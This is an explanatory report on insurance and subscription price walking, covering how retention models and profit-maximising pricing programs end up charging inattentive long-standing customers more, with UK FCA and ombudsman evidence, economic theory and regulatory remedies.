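# How profit-optimising systems learn to exploit user inattention, and how rules constrain it

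## Inattentive customers and the systems that set their prices

Insurers, streaming services and other firms that bill the same customers year after year set many of their prices and offers with statistical models, experiments and learning algorithms. A firm gives such a system a target, usually profit or the share of customers who stay, and the system adjusts prices or page designs to raise it. The system can end up charging more to customers who do not check what they pay, in some firms because managers intended it and in others because nobody looked at who was paying more. The best records of the practice come from British home and motor insurance, where the regulator collected firms' pricing data, and from subscriptions that people forget or struggle to cancel.

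The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, reported a typical insurance case in its newsletter, *ombudsman news* (2018). Mr A, a man in his eighties with dementia, had insured his two-bedroom terraced house with the same company for 15 years. The policy renewed automatically each year, and he never made a claim. He paid £200 at the start, and the price hardly changed for four years. It then rose by 15% in the fifth year and by similar amounts after that. By the time his nephew went through the household papers, it had reached £1,400, while the same insurer was quoting £300 online for more comprehensive cover. The insurer's renewal letters called Mr A a valued customer, listed his discounts and told him he did not need to do anything unless his circumstances had changed. The insurer said the price was correct and attributed the gap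 to "online discounts". The ombudsman disagreed and told it to refund the difference from the fifth year on, with interest.

Price walking means raising a customer's price at successive renewals for reasons other than the cost of serving them. In *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, reported that most of the firms it sampled did this. It also reported that six million home and motor policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their risk.

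A renewal price can rise for reasons other than price walking. In another complaint, which the ombudsman rejected, a customer called Dana had made two claims, and her insurer had raised her home's flood rating from low to high after it began assessing individual addresses instead of postcodes. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer complains about price increases of their insurance policy at renewal* records that the insurer could tie the increases to its view of the risk. A better test is to compare the renewal price with the equivalent new business price, which is what the firm would quote the same customer through the same channel if they were new.

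### Inattention, inertia and switching cost

Inertia means staying with a supplier or a default for any reason. One reason is inattention, which means the customer does not notice or review a price, renewal or charge that they would act on if they did. Another is switching cost, meaning the time, money or trouble of leaving, which can deter even an attentive customer.

Real customers mix these. Mr N, a householder, is close to pure inattention. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4993871*, his renewal notice went to his junk folder, the policy renewed in September 2023 at £170.63 a month, and he didn't notice until January. His insurer attributed the increase to weather risk, so a customer can be inattentive without anyone raising his price for staying. Some people choose not to engage. The Service's *Insurance pricing and renewals* lists other reasons for silence at renewal,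 including illness, having no internet access, trust that the insurer rewards loyalty, and a mistaken belief that the mortgage ties the customer to the policy.

A customer's attention can also change over time. Mr D, another of the ombudsman's 2018 cases, rang his home insurer every year for six years to ask for a better price. Then he was promoted, worked longer hours and stopped calling. Four years later, his renewal quote was £500, while the insurer's website offered a similar policy for £150. The ombudsman rejected his complaint because he plainly knew he could shop around.

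A firm can seldom tell from its records whether customers who renew overlooked a better deal or decided that switching wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose that 100 customers receive a renewal quote, 30 of them could do better elsewhere, and 10 leave. Only 10 of the 30 may have opened the letter, or all 30 may have read it and 20 decided that the saving was too small to justify the effort. The firm's database would show 100 quotes and 90 renewals in both cases.

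Economists with far better data have had the same problem. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment-card records for ten American subscription services. When a bank replaces a card, subscribers usually have to enter new details to keep a service going, and many more of them drop out that month. The economists fitted two models to this pattern. In one, a subscriber makes an active decision in an ordinary month only with probability λ, which is below 1, and otherwise goes on paying. In the other, the subscriber decides every month but must bear a cost κ to cancel. Both models fitted the pattern closely, so the economists could not tell from the fit which was right. They think inattention is probably the stronger force but call their evidence for that circumstantial.

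Distinguishing inattention from switching costs requires information beyond the record of who renewed. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) studied the American public programme that subsidises prescription-drug insurance for older people. They reasoned that a shock to someone's current plan, such as a premium increase, can prompt them to start looking, whereas the features of rival plans can sway only people who are already looking. This let them use shocks to the current plan to estimate attention, and rival plans' features to estimate the choice that follows. They found that both inattention and switching costs contributed to people staying in their plans.

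The FCA surveyed insurance customers on what they would pay to avoid the effort of switching and how much they understood about renewal pricing. It then compared the answers with the margin each customer paid, which is the part of the price above the cost of the risk and of running the policy. Margins did not rise with switching costs, but they were higher among people who knew little about how the market works, by 6 percentage points in home insurance and 1 point in motor. This points towards inattention but does not rule out switching costs, since home customers who knew of a better deal but thought it not worth the hassle also paid high margins, and the FCA acknowledged that switching costs are hard to estimate.

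The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reminder may help someone who forgot to cancel, but it does nothing for someone who remembers and dreads the phone call. An easy cancellation button helps the second person but not the first. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, conclude more generally that policymakers who want to remove a particular obstacle must know which one is operating, while those who steer people firmly towards better options, through regulation or defaults, can get by with knowing less.

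### Automatic renewal and the meaning of silence

Under an automatic-renewal clause, a contract continues on the terms in the renewal notice unless the customer objects before a set date, so renewal is the default. The customer agrees once, at purchase, that later silence will count as acceptance, without knowing what the later prices will be.

Automatic renewal clauses are useful because people forget to renew. A lapsed home policy leaves a house uninsured, and in Britain it is illegal to drive without valid third-party cover. But customers usually have less choice than the clauses imply. Every firm in the FCA's sample offered automatic renewal at the first sale, mostly on an opt-out basis, and in most cases the FCA saw, customers had to phone to cancel it, even if they had bought online.

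In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021) studied low-income members of the same American drug programme, a setting that could show whether customers who do nothing like the plan they are in. They note that the pull of the default and the real costs of moving usually "cannot be separately identified", because the default is to stay. For these members, the default is sometimes to move. Each year insurers bid to offer plans, and officials calculate a subsidy from the average bid. If a plan's bid is below the subsidy, members who do nothing stay in it. If the bid is above the subsidy, the programme moves them to another plan chosen at random. Many bids fall close to the subsidy, and no insurer knows in advance what it will be, so members of plans with bids just above and just below it are comparable.

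Just below the line, almost nobody changed plan. Just above it, members were moved to a new plan by default, which raised the share who changed to 97%. If members had been staying because they were attached to their plans or wanted to avoid the real costs of a new one, many would have opted out of the move, but hardly any did. They followed the default whether it kept them in their plan or moved them. These were poor and mostly elderly people choosing among subsidised drug plans, so the figure does not apply to car insurance, but it does show that renewing without acting can be weak evidence of what someone wants.

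A firm can learn about a customer's habits from their silence. As a rule of thumb, the Financial Ombudsman Service treats a relationship as "inert" once a customer has gone more than four years without engaging, usually at the fifth renewal, because the insurer should have realised by then that the customer was inactive. Its decision *DRN-3439383* applied this rule to Mr and Mrs B, whose home premium with UK Insurance Limited rose from £264.60 in 2009 to £620.48 in 2020. Insurers can also use this knowledge to set prices. A few firms told the FCA that they treated automatic renewal as a predictor of willingness to pay, so accepting an automatic renewal clause could raise a customer's later prices.

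### Optimisers and objectives

An optimiser is any procedure that adjusts prices, offers or designs to raise a measured target, called its objective. It may be a pricing model that analysts rerun every month, a programme of experiments on a website, or an algorithm that updates itself after each sale. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the research, describes a learning algorithm that sets prices, has profit as its objective, and improves its choices as results come in. Besides profit, the insurers that the FCA studied optimised for retention, customer numbers, or conversion (the share of quotes that become sales).

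An optimiser can profit from a bias without having any concept of it. For example, an imaginary insurer earns £40 a year on each of 200 customers and is considering a £50 price increase. Half of the customers compare prices, and 60 of those 100 would leave, so the profit on them would fall from £4,000 to £3,600. The other half never open the renewal letter, and only five of them would leave, so the profit on them would rise from £4,000 to £8,550. A simple program that is given a predicted renewal rate for each half and instructed to maximise profit would raise the price only for the customers who don't open the letter. The calculation doesn't include why customers renew, so the result would be the same if they stayed because they loved the brand or were too ill to switch.

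How much harm a high price does, though, depends greatly on why the customer accepts it. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at Harvard, accepts some individual pricing as a way to let more people buy. He objects to high prices that customers accept because of a misperception, where he thinks the harm is significantly larger. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein similarly expect algorithms in general to help well-informed consumers and hurt those who lack information or have behavioural biases. An optimiser that has only renewal rates cannot tell these two groups apart.

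### How far firms intend it

A firm may deliberately charge inattentive people more, but there is little proof of this because it would take an internal document or a pricing rule keyed to inattention itself. The closest evidence in the FCA's report is that at least one insurer used renewal status as a predictor and, as a result, charged higher margins to customers who renewed automatically. Complaint files more often show that a firm knew a customer was inattentive than that it planned to exploit this. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer complains about price increase over time and misleading information at renewal*, an insurer argued that clearer letters would have made no difference to a customer called Qasim because he was "inert". It could explain the first five years of increases, which recovered his introductory discount, but not the later ones. The insurer's response is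 damaging, but it came after the complaint and does not establish what the pricing team intended years earlier.

More commonly, a firm reaches inattentive people by targeting customers with low price sensitivity, whose chance of buying falls little when the price rises. Insurers told the FCA that they priced on the likelihood of renewal and on expected lifetime profit. In an Australian lawsuit over a system of this type, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) alleges that two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG ran a process called Renewal Optimisation (*Third Further Amended Originating Process*, 2025). According to ASIC, the process used a demand model, which estimates how likely each customer is to renew at each price, to give smaller relative increases to policies that were less likely to renew at higher prices. ASIC says that, as a result, the companies raised some loyal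 customers' premiums before applying the loyalty discounts they had advertised. The companies deny misleading anyone (Capital Brief, *ASIC sues IAG units for allegedly misleading home insurance customers*), and the case was still undecided in February 2026, when the judge ruled on a dispute over one document (Rofe, 2026). Proving ASIC's allegations about the model would show that the insurers targeted people likely to stay, but that group also includes contented customers who know exactly what they pay.

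Other firms set a profit target and never check who pays. In a letter to insurers' chief executives, the FCA (2018) complained that some firms lacked appropriate and effective pricing strategies. A year later, most reports to pricing committees and boards still covered broad matters such as complaints and claims, and a few firms gave the regulator no evidence that they tracked how prices affected different groups of customers. Some insurers held so little information about people on discontinued policies that they applied a single increase to all of them each year. Although this method didn't single anyone out, the customers who stayed long enough to pay a tenth increase were disproportionately likely to be people who never checked their prices.

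Firms can move between these positions. A few insurers that reviewed their pricing factors found that some unintentionally correlated with signs of vulnerability, and changed or dropped those factors. If they had kept using them unchanged after finding this, it would have become hard to call the effect unintended.

### Four kinds of rule

Regulators must decide whether a rule should depend on what the firm intended and on why the customer stayed. A disclosure rule requires firms to give customers information or reminders, such as last year's price next to this year's. A rule on inputs or purpose forbids firms from using certain data or pricing for certain reasons, such as setting margins by how likely a customer is to renew. A design rule governs the steps customers must go through, for instance by requiring firms to make leaving as easy as joining. An outcome-based rule limits a measurable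 result for customers, whatever method or intention produced it. Britain introduced one at the start of 2022, when what The Independent's *Ombudsman receives complaints over insurance premium rises* calls an "insurance pricing shake-up" stopped home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than new ones.

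## Why inattention is profitable even in a competitive market

Competition protects customers who compare prices, because an insurer that overcharges them at renewal loses them, but it does much less for customers who never look. Insurers that expect to profit from these customers at renewal compete to sign them up, often at first-year prices below cost, and the renewal increases then pay for the discounts. An insurer can therefore charge its inattentive customers far more than they cost and still earn only an ordinary return.

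### The renewal margin

Suppose it costs a firm c to serve a customer for a year, and the firm offers renewal at a price p. The customer accepts with probability r(p), which falls as the price rises, so the firm's expected profit is (p − c)r(p).

A small price increase has two effects. The firm collects more from customers who renew, and it loses the margin, p − c, on those who leave because of the increase. The slope r′(p), a negative number, measures how fast they leave. At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss, so r(p) + (p − c)r′(p) = 0, which rearranges to

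p − c = −r(p)/r′(p).

The most profitable margin is higher when customers respond less to price. Suppose 90 customers in 100 renew at the current price and another £1 would drive one of them away. The increase raises profit as long as the margin per customer is below about £90. If another £1 would drive away only one customer in 200, the increase raises profit until the margin reaches about £180.

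When a customer leaves, the firm also loses the profit on later renewals. If that profit is worth V, the firm maximises (p − c + V)r(p), and its best margin becomes −r(p)/r′(p) − V. The same formula explains introductory offers if r(p) is the chance that a new customer buys. People comparing near-identical quotes respond so strongly to price that −r(p)/r′(p) is close to zero, so the entry price is about c − V.

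If a firm has to charge a whole group one price, the customers who would leave over a high price can hold it down for those who wouldn't. An FCA proposal for savings accounts relied on this effect, and would have made each bank pay a single interest rate to all its longer-standing savers. *Which direction is the FCA walking on prices?*, a note from Oxera, an economics consultancy that advises insurers, describes this as using the "mildly inert" to protect the "highly inert". The protection fails if the firm earns more by charging a high price and losing the price-sensitive customers.

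### A two-year example

A firm signs up 1,000 customers, who each cost £200 a year to insure. In the second year, 600 of them are inattentive and renew at any price up to £320. The other 400 compare prices and leave if the firm charges more than the £200 that rivals quote. (Rivals don't go below £200 because the example ends after two years, so they would have no later renewal from which to recover a discount.)

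The firm makes no profit if it renews everyone at £200. Above £200 it loses all 400 attentive customers, but the other 600 stay at any price up to £320, so £320 is the most profitable price. At that price the firm earns 600 × £120 = £72,000, or £72 for every customer it signed up.

If one firm sells first-year cover at £200, a rival can charge £190 and still make a profit over the two years. Firms keep undercutting each other until the first-year price reaches £128, when the £72 loss on each new customer equals the profit from renewals.

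| | First year | Second year | Total | Against the £400 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 attentive customers | £128 | £200, from a rival | £328 | £72 less |
| 600 inattentive customers | £128 | £320 | £448 | £48 more |
| Average | £128 | £272 | £400 | equal |

The inattentive customers overpay by £28,800 in total and the attentive ones underpay by the same amount, so a regulator who looked only for excess profits would find none.

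Prices also depend on how many customers are inattentive. If 400 of the 600 inattentive customers learned to shop around, renewals would earn only £24 for each customer signed up, and the first-year price would rise to £176. The 200 who still didn't shop around would then pay £496 over two years instead of £448, because fewer customers would be funding discounts for more people.

### Switching costs and introductory bargains

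Economists have closely studied this price pattern in markets where changing supplier is costly. In their survey of that work, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call it "bargains followed by ripoffs". In their simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. Supplying the customer costs either firm c per period, and changing supplier costs the customer s. In the second period, the current supplier can charge just under c + s, because switching to a rival that charges c would cost the customer c + s in total. Both firms foresee this, so they compete in the first period until the price falls to c − s.

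If serving a customer costs the firm £200 a year and switching costs the customer £50, the customer pays £150 in the first year and £250 in the second. The total is £400, the same as if switching were free. Whether the customer foresees the increase makes no difference, because competition has already lowered the first-year price by the same amount. No customer subsidises another, since everyone who pays the high price has already had the low one. The subsidy in the two-year example arises because some customers take the low price and then leave.

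This result depends on firms returning all their later profit to customers as lower entry prices. But a very low price can attract people who leave as soon as it ends, so firms may spend some of the money on advertising and other marketing instead. Suppose the firm in the two-year example spends £40 of its £72 this way. Its entry price is then £168, attentive customers pay £368 over two years, and inattentive ones pay £488. The firm still breaks even, but its customers pay £40 more on average.

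Competition may also be too weak to return the profit to customers. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1997 two-firm model by Chen in which customers have different switching costs. Customers who leave one firm can only go to the other, so both firms keep some profit. Taylor showed in 2003 that competition for new customers eliminates this profit when three or more firms sell the same product. Based on the theory as a whole, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise profits, though they knew of no convincing evidence from real markets, only supportive laboratory experiments.

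### Customers who misjudge their own behaviour

Some people sign up for a cheap first year intending to shop around when it ends, and then don't. In 2004, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier built a theory of contracts for such customers. These customers have good intentions but later give in to temptation or delay, and they underestimate how often they will do so.

A firm can profit from that misjudgement by moving charges to where the customer doesn't expect to pay them. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance of renewing without looking, when the true chance is 60%. Adding £10 to the renewal price brings the firm £6 on average, but the customer expects it to cost only £1 on average. The firm can take £1 off the entry price, leave the offer looking just as good and keep £5. If rivals do the same, competition forces the firm to take the remaining £5 off the entry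 price too. DellaVigna and Malmendier predict that firms will load charges towards the end of a contract and make leaving harder. They also predict that gyms will charge less than cost per visit, because members overestimate how often they will go, and that lenders will charge more than cost for borrowing that people don't expect to do.

Their later study of American health clubs fits the theory. Members on monthly contracts paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit, and gave up $600 in savings on average (summarised in Balzer and Young, 2026, *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*).

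The argument fails once people correctly predict their own behaviour, which experience can teach them to do. Balzer and Young cite research on payday loans, where mistakes are costly and frequent. It found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow again. Annual insurance renewals give people far fewer chances to learn, and someone who never opens the renewal letter may not learn even once a year.

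### Why rivals don't educate customers

In the two-year example, an honest insurer that charged £200 in both years and warned everyone about its rivals' renewal prices would win no business. Customers who ignored the warning would choose a rival's £128 first-year price over £200. Customers who believed it would also do better with the £128 deal, because they could leave after a year and pay £328 in total instead of £400.

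A firm that teaches consumers to avoid a rival's hidden charges may not win their business, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when booking end up spending $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore brings the advertised room price down to $80. An imaginary rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and tells everyone that Hilton charges for them. The newly educated guests stay at Hilton, but bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. Even if avoiding the extras is an inconvenience equivalent to $10, their total is $90, less than the $100 they would pay at Transparent. The campaign loses Hilton money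 and gains Transparent nothing, so neither hotel has a reason to run one, even if advertising is free.

Gabaix and Laibson derive a condition for firms to keep such prices hidden, or "shrouded". When an add-on costs nothing to supply, firms hide its price if α is greater than e/p̄, where α is the share of customers who overlook the charge, p̄ is the most a firm can charge, and e is the effort of avoiding the charge, valued in money. Their model concerns add-ons, but a renewal price works in much the same way for buyers who ignore it when choosing a policy. In the two-year example, the overcharge is £120. If leaving takes £30 worth of effort, e/p̄ is 25%. The share of inattentive customers is 60%, which is high enough to sustain the high renewal price.

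The subsidy disappears if avoiding the charge is hard enough. If leaving took £80 worth of effort, the firm would earn the most by renewing everyone at £280, making £80 a customer instead of £72. Nobody would leave, the entry price would fall to £120, and everyone would pay £400 over the two years, as in Farrell and Klemperer's model. The subsidy also disappears if too few customers are inattentive. If leaving took £30 worth of effort and fewer than a quarter of customers were inattentive, the firm would earn more by renewing everyone at £230.

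Gabaix and Laibson expect particular hidden charges to fade as customers learn about them or read consumer magazines, and new ones to replace them. They cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have held their accounts. Under price walking, by contrast, insurance premiums rise the longer a customer keeps renewing. A likely reason is that a bank customer who pays a penalty fee sees it and learns from it, whereas an inattentive policyholder has nothing to compare the new premium with.

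### When buyers and sellers adapt

These theories mostly take the number of inattentive customers as fixed. In Balzer and Young's model, people can spend time and effort to understand their own mistakes, and they do so when the mistakes become expensive enough. A single seller must therefore balance how much it takes from each naive customer against how many remain naive. This trade-off has the same form as the renewal-pricing formula, with the share who stay naive in place of r(p). Suppose the saving that would make checking worth the effort varies evenly across customers from nothing to £120. An overcharge of £120 would lead all of them to check. The seller earns most by overcharging £60, at which point half its customers still don't check.

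Competition can remove this restraint. A firm that exploited its naive customers less and still broke even would have to offer them a deal that looked worse, and they would go to a rival. Balzer and Young find that competition can therefore increase exploitation, and in some cases leave consumers worse off overall, counting the effort they put into protecting themselves. In those cases more people become sophisticated, so a rise in shopping around can be a sign that inattention has become more expensive.

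Customers who foresee their own forgetfulness also restrain sellers. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. Customers know what the service is worth to them, but remembering to cancel takes effort. A longer trial brings in more money from people who forget, but it also makes the offer less attractive at the start, which limits the length of trial the firm will choose. The model predicts higher subscription prices after longer trials.

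Buyers can also try to influence what a seller learns about them. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller that repeatedly offers a product to the same buyer and adjusts the price after each response. Naive buyers accept any price below what the product is worth to them, while sophisticated buyers sometimes refuse such a price to get a lower one later.

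Over two rounds, adding a few naive buyers when nearly all buyers are sophisticated lowers the seller's revenue, because a refusal becomes more believable, since it might come from a naive buyer who truly values the product less. But over an unlimited number of rounds, in a plausible class of outcomes, the seller earns close to what it could have earned by committing to its prices in advance, however few buyers are naive. These buyers have no rival seller to go to, so the results apply better to a retailer tailoring discounts to account holders than to car insurance.

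### The case for price walking and the replies

Price walking gives new customers a low initial price, and it can push prices down generally. If a firm must charge old and new customers the same, every cut it makes to attract new ones also goes to people who would have stayed anyway. A firm with many inert customers, which Farrell and Klemperer call a "fat cat", therefore has little reason to cut. Separate prices for new customers let firms compete for each other's customers. In Chen's two-firm model, both firms earn less when they can charge old and new customers differently, although consumers may still lose overall because of the cost of switching.

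*The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) summarises work by Armstrong and Vickers on two firms whose customers are either captive, through habit, loyalty or inattention, or willing to buy from whichever firm is cheaper. If the firms can tell the two groups apart, captives pay the monopoly price and the others pay a price equal to cost. Separating customers in this way harms consumers as a whole when the firms have similar numbers of captives, but can help them when one firm has far more than the other. The model has no earlier stage at which firms compete to sign up future captives, so it leaves out the cheap first year that defenders of price walking emphasise.

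A second defence is that price differences let a firm cover its fixed costs while still serving people who couldn't afford a uniform price. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) says that price discrimination has ambiguous overall effects and generally has to bring in many new buyers to raise total welfare. Price walking might bring in many new buyers of home contents insurance, which people can go without. The argument is weaker for motor insurance, which drivers have to buy anyway. A household that can only just afford £128 would also struggle to pay £320 a year later.

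However, much of the switching is wasteful. The 400 attentive customers in the two-year example leave a firm that can insure them for £200 to join another that can insure them for the same amount. If each spends £30 worth of time switching, together they spend £12,000 worth of time without reducing anyone's costs. Some may move to a firm with higher costs, since the prices they compare don't reflect costs. Marketing can use up more money.

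Hidden charges may transfer more money between customers than they waste. Gabaix and Laibson expect this, and Tekdir's analysis suggests one reason it could be true of insurance. Uneven prices cost consumers more than firms gain when higher prices make people buy less. But if everyone buys exactly one unit, as is nearly the case in motor insurance, uneven prices only transfer money.

Whether the transfer is regressive, meaning that poorer people pay for richer people's discounts, depends on who is inattentive, which the theory does not specify. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of American mortgages in which better-educated borrowers paid less, after allowing for their risk of default. The FCA found that insurance customers who knew little about renewal pricing paid higher margins, which also suggests a regressive transfer, although knowledge of the market is only a rough guide to income.

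## How renewal-pricing models find customers who will not leave

To choose a profitable renewal price, an insurer has to estimate how much a customer's chance of renewing falls as the price rises. It can do this from its own records of what it charged in past years and who stayed. If long-standing customers seldom leave over an increase, a model fitted to those records will predict that similar customers will stay too, so analysts don't need to look for loyal customers themselves.

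### From claims cost to renewal price

Most firms in the FCA's market study set prices by adding a margin to the claims they expected from the customer and the expense of winning the customer and running the policy. A risk model estimates the claims from details such as the policyholder's age and whether the house has a smoke detector. The FCA focused on the margin rather than these estimates. Most firms varied the margin from customer to customer, and only one firm in the sample added the same margin to all its business.

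Firms set the margin with the help of a demand model, which at renewal they call a retention model. Analysts start with a table of past renewals. Each row records the old price, the new price, what the firm knew about the customer, and whether the customer stayed. A standard way to turn such a table into predictions is logistic regression, which assumes that

ln[r / (1 − r)] = a − bx,

where r is the probability of renewal, x is the percentage increase in price, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number a reflects how likely the customer is to renew at an unchanged price, and b reflects how strongly the customer reacts to an increase. The software picks the values that best fit the recorded decisions. If the analysts let a and b depend on tenure, age or sales channel, each type of customer gets a separate curve.

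The pricing models that the FCA examined used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Firms set the final price or the margin using factors that included customers' occupations, where they shopped, their web browser, the time of day and month when they bought, their credit history, and whether the policy renewed automatically. Some of these may be related to risk, but analysts keep a factor in a demand model if it improves the prediction of who will renew, whatever the reason for the connection.

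An optimisation program then uses the predicted curves to search for the prices that maximise the firm's objective. Many firms look further ahead than one year. Their lifetime-value models add up the profit they expect from later renewals and extra cover, and subtract the costs. In the FCA's sample, firms assumed in these models that home customers would stay longer than motor customers, so motor insurers had less time to recover a first-year discount. Most firms also set limits on the final price, such as a maximum margin.

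Analysts update the model with data from each round of renewals. But ordinary renewals can be poor evidence of how customers respond to price. An insurer that has always given its oldest customers a 15% increase has no record of what they would do at 5%, and cannot tell how many left because of the price. Firms in the FCA's sample therefore kept testing small price changes and measuring the effect on sales and renewals.

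The current insurer also learns things about a customer that its rivals can't see. A rival asked for a quote doesn't know that the customer accepted seven price increases without a phone call. The FCA pointed out that if every firm could identify the customers likely to be most profitable, they would all compete hard for them.

### A worked example

An imaginary insurer charges £300 a year for a policy that costs £250 to supply, and is choosing between a 5% and a 15% increase. Its demand model predicts the renewal rates below. Expected profit is the margin multiplied by the chance of renewal, so a first-year customer who gets the 5% increase is worth £65 × 0.8 = £52.

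| | Renew after 5% rise (£315) | Expected profit | Renew after 15% rise (£345) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year customers | 80% | £52.00 | 50% | £47.50 |
| Eighth-year customers | 95% | £61.75 | 92% | £87.40 |

A program instructed to maximise profit will raise the price by 5% for first-year customers and by 15% for eighth-year customers, even though its programmers wrote no code about loyalty. They gave it an objective and the renewal records, in which tenure may have been one of hundreds of columns.

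With these renewal rates, b in the logistic formula is about 0.14 for first-year customers and 0.05 for eighth-year customers. If increases are not limited, the program will choose about 8% for the first group and 48% for the second. The second figure is little better than a guess, because the model has no data on how customers react to increases above 15%. That gives even an insurer that cares nothing about fairness a good reason to limit what the program can do.

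An objective that sounds gentler can produce the same pattern. Suppose the managers have 100 customers in each group and want to keep as many as possible while raising prices by an average of 10%. The table compares three ways to allocate the increase, using the fitted curves to estimate retention at 10%.

| Rise for first-year customers | Rise for eighth-year customers | Renewals out of 200 | Expected profit |
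|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 160 | £12,826 |
| 5% | 15% | 172 | £13,940 |
| 15% | 5% | 145 | £10,925 |

Raising prices most for the longest-standing customers both keeps the most customers and earns the most money. Managers could truthfully tell their board that they had asked the program to improve retention.

Tenure can predict renewal well because attentive customers leave early. Suppose 1,000 people join an insurer. Half of them compare prices every year, and 50% of those remaining in this group leave at each renewal. The other half rarely compare prices, and only 5% of those remaining leave each time. After seven renewals, about four of the first group and 349 of the second are left. A customer in their eighth year is therefore almost certainly someone who rarely compares prices, even though nobody's habits have changed.

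Deleting the tenure column may not remove the effect, because other columns can partly indicate how long a customer has stayed. Examples are an old version of the policy that the firm no longer sells, or the size of a discount that grows with each year of membership. If the program keeps raising the price by 15% at each renewal, a £300 premium passes £600 at the fifth increase, even if the cost of cover never changes.

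The managers of this firm never decided to penalise loyal customers, and they may not know that they are doing so unless somebody breaks down the price increases by how long customers have been with the firm.

### What the FCA found in insurers' records

The FCA's market study ran from 2018 to 2020. It followed an earlier review in which the regulator found that long-standing home insurance customers paid significantly more on average than newer ones. In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice also complained to Britain's competition authority about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance.

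For the study, the FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 businesses that set prices. The records contained nearly 7 million observations on home insurance and 10 million on motor, covering about 6 million separate policies. The insurers in the sample wrote 91% of home insurance and 76% of motor insurance, measured by premiums. The records included prices and costs, so the FCA could compare what firms charged people who cost the same to insure. It also surveyed more than 10,000 customers online and over 1,200 by telephone, and matched some of their answers to their policies.

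Firms typically sold the first year at a discount, sometimes below cost, and raised the margin over the following renewals until they had recovered the loss. Many then kept raising it. The number of renewals needed to reach the target margin depended on the firm's pricing model.

Prices depended on more than tenure. Some people paid high prices after less than four years with their insurer, and firms charged customers of the same tenure different amounts according to their estimated willingness to accept a price. The FCA concluded that insurers aimed their increases at people who were less likely to switch. When setting prices, most firms factored in how likely a customer was to switch or accept an increase.

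The FCA counted six million policyholders paying high prices in 2018, roughly one for every eight of the more than 45 million home and motor policies sold that year. They would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. That is about £200 each, and equivalent to almost 7% of all home and motor premiums.

These figures measure how far some customers' prices were above average. They don't show how much consumers as a whole lost, because other customers with the same risk paid less than average. The FCA also estimated that firms spent £2.3 billion a year on attracting new business, and expected all consumers to bear this cost through higher prices. Some of that spending would have been useful under any pricing system, since people need to find out what is on sale. But the average price already includes it, so the £1.2 billion leaves out any waste from firms paying to win each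 other's customers. The FCA found that firms made most of their profit outside underwriting, from sources such as add-ons, instalment loans, fees and investments. That fits a market in which firms use high renewal margins to fund cheap first years.

In the survey, one in three customers who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience. That alone doesn't show that firms charged vulnerable people more, because the proportion among all policyholders may be just as high. The income figures are stronger evidence. Among people with combined buildings and contents insurance, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The FCA also found a link between automatic renewal and higher prices in home insurance, but not in motor insurance.

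Customers couldn't learn any of this from their renewal letters. Some letters gave rising costs or tax as the reason for an increase, but none mentioned the end of an introductory offer or anything else about the firm's pricing practices. Some firms would negotiate with customers who phoned about the price, but none of the renewal documents the FCA reviewed mentioned this. At firms that allowed discounts, software could calculate how much staff might offer, based on the renewal premium, the number of other products the customer held and the customer's lifetime value. Customers who didn't read the letter paid the price first quoted, even though they might have got a lower one by phoning.

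### Limits on price changes

By 2019, insurers were responding to criticism of their renewal pricing mainly by setting limits. More firms were capping the margin they could earn from any one customer, although firms with many overcharged customers usually brought the margins down over several renewals. Most firms had added protections for people who might be vulnerable. Some capped the tenure or age used in the model. With a five-year cap on tenure, for example, the model treats a customer of 15 years like a customer of five. Others stopped optimising prices for customers above a certain age. One firm had tested or launched a product that promised a renewal price no higher than the equivalent new business price, a limit the FCA later imposed across the market.

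Limits on price changes can also work against customers, depending on whose increases and reductions they hold back. In 2020, the American newsroom The Markup and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports published an analysis of a car insurance plan that Allstate had filed in Maryland in 2013. Allstate said its premiums no longer matched its customers' risks. It proposed using a retention model to move about 93,000 customers gradually towards new prices, with the stated aim that fewer would leave because of a sudden increase. The journalists found that the plan allowed increases of up to 20% for customers who already paid the highest premiums, but only about 5% for other customers. Reductions were limited to about half a percent. Maryland's regulator rejected the plan. The largest increases would have fallen on big spenders, who weren't necessarily the longest-standing or least attentive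 customers.

Insurance Australia Limited, a subsidiary of IAG, lost track of how its limits on premium changes affected the discounts it had promised. It limited how far each customer's premium could move from one year to the next, which the industry calls "capping and cupping". According to Rofe (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, the pricing algorithm applied these limits after the discounts. Suppose a customer paid A$1,000 last year, and this year's premium is calculated as A$950 before a 10% discount and A$855 after it. If the premium can't fall by more than 5%, the customer pays A$950 and gets no benefit from the discount.

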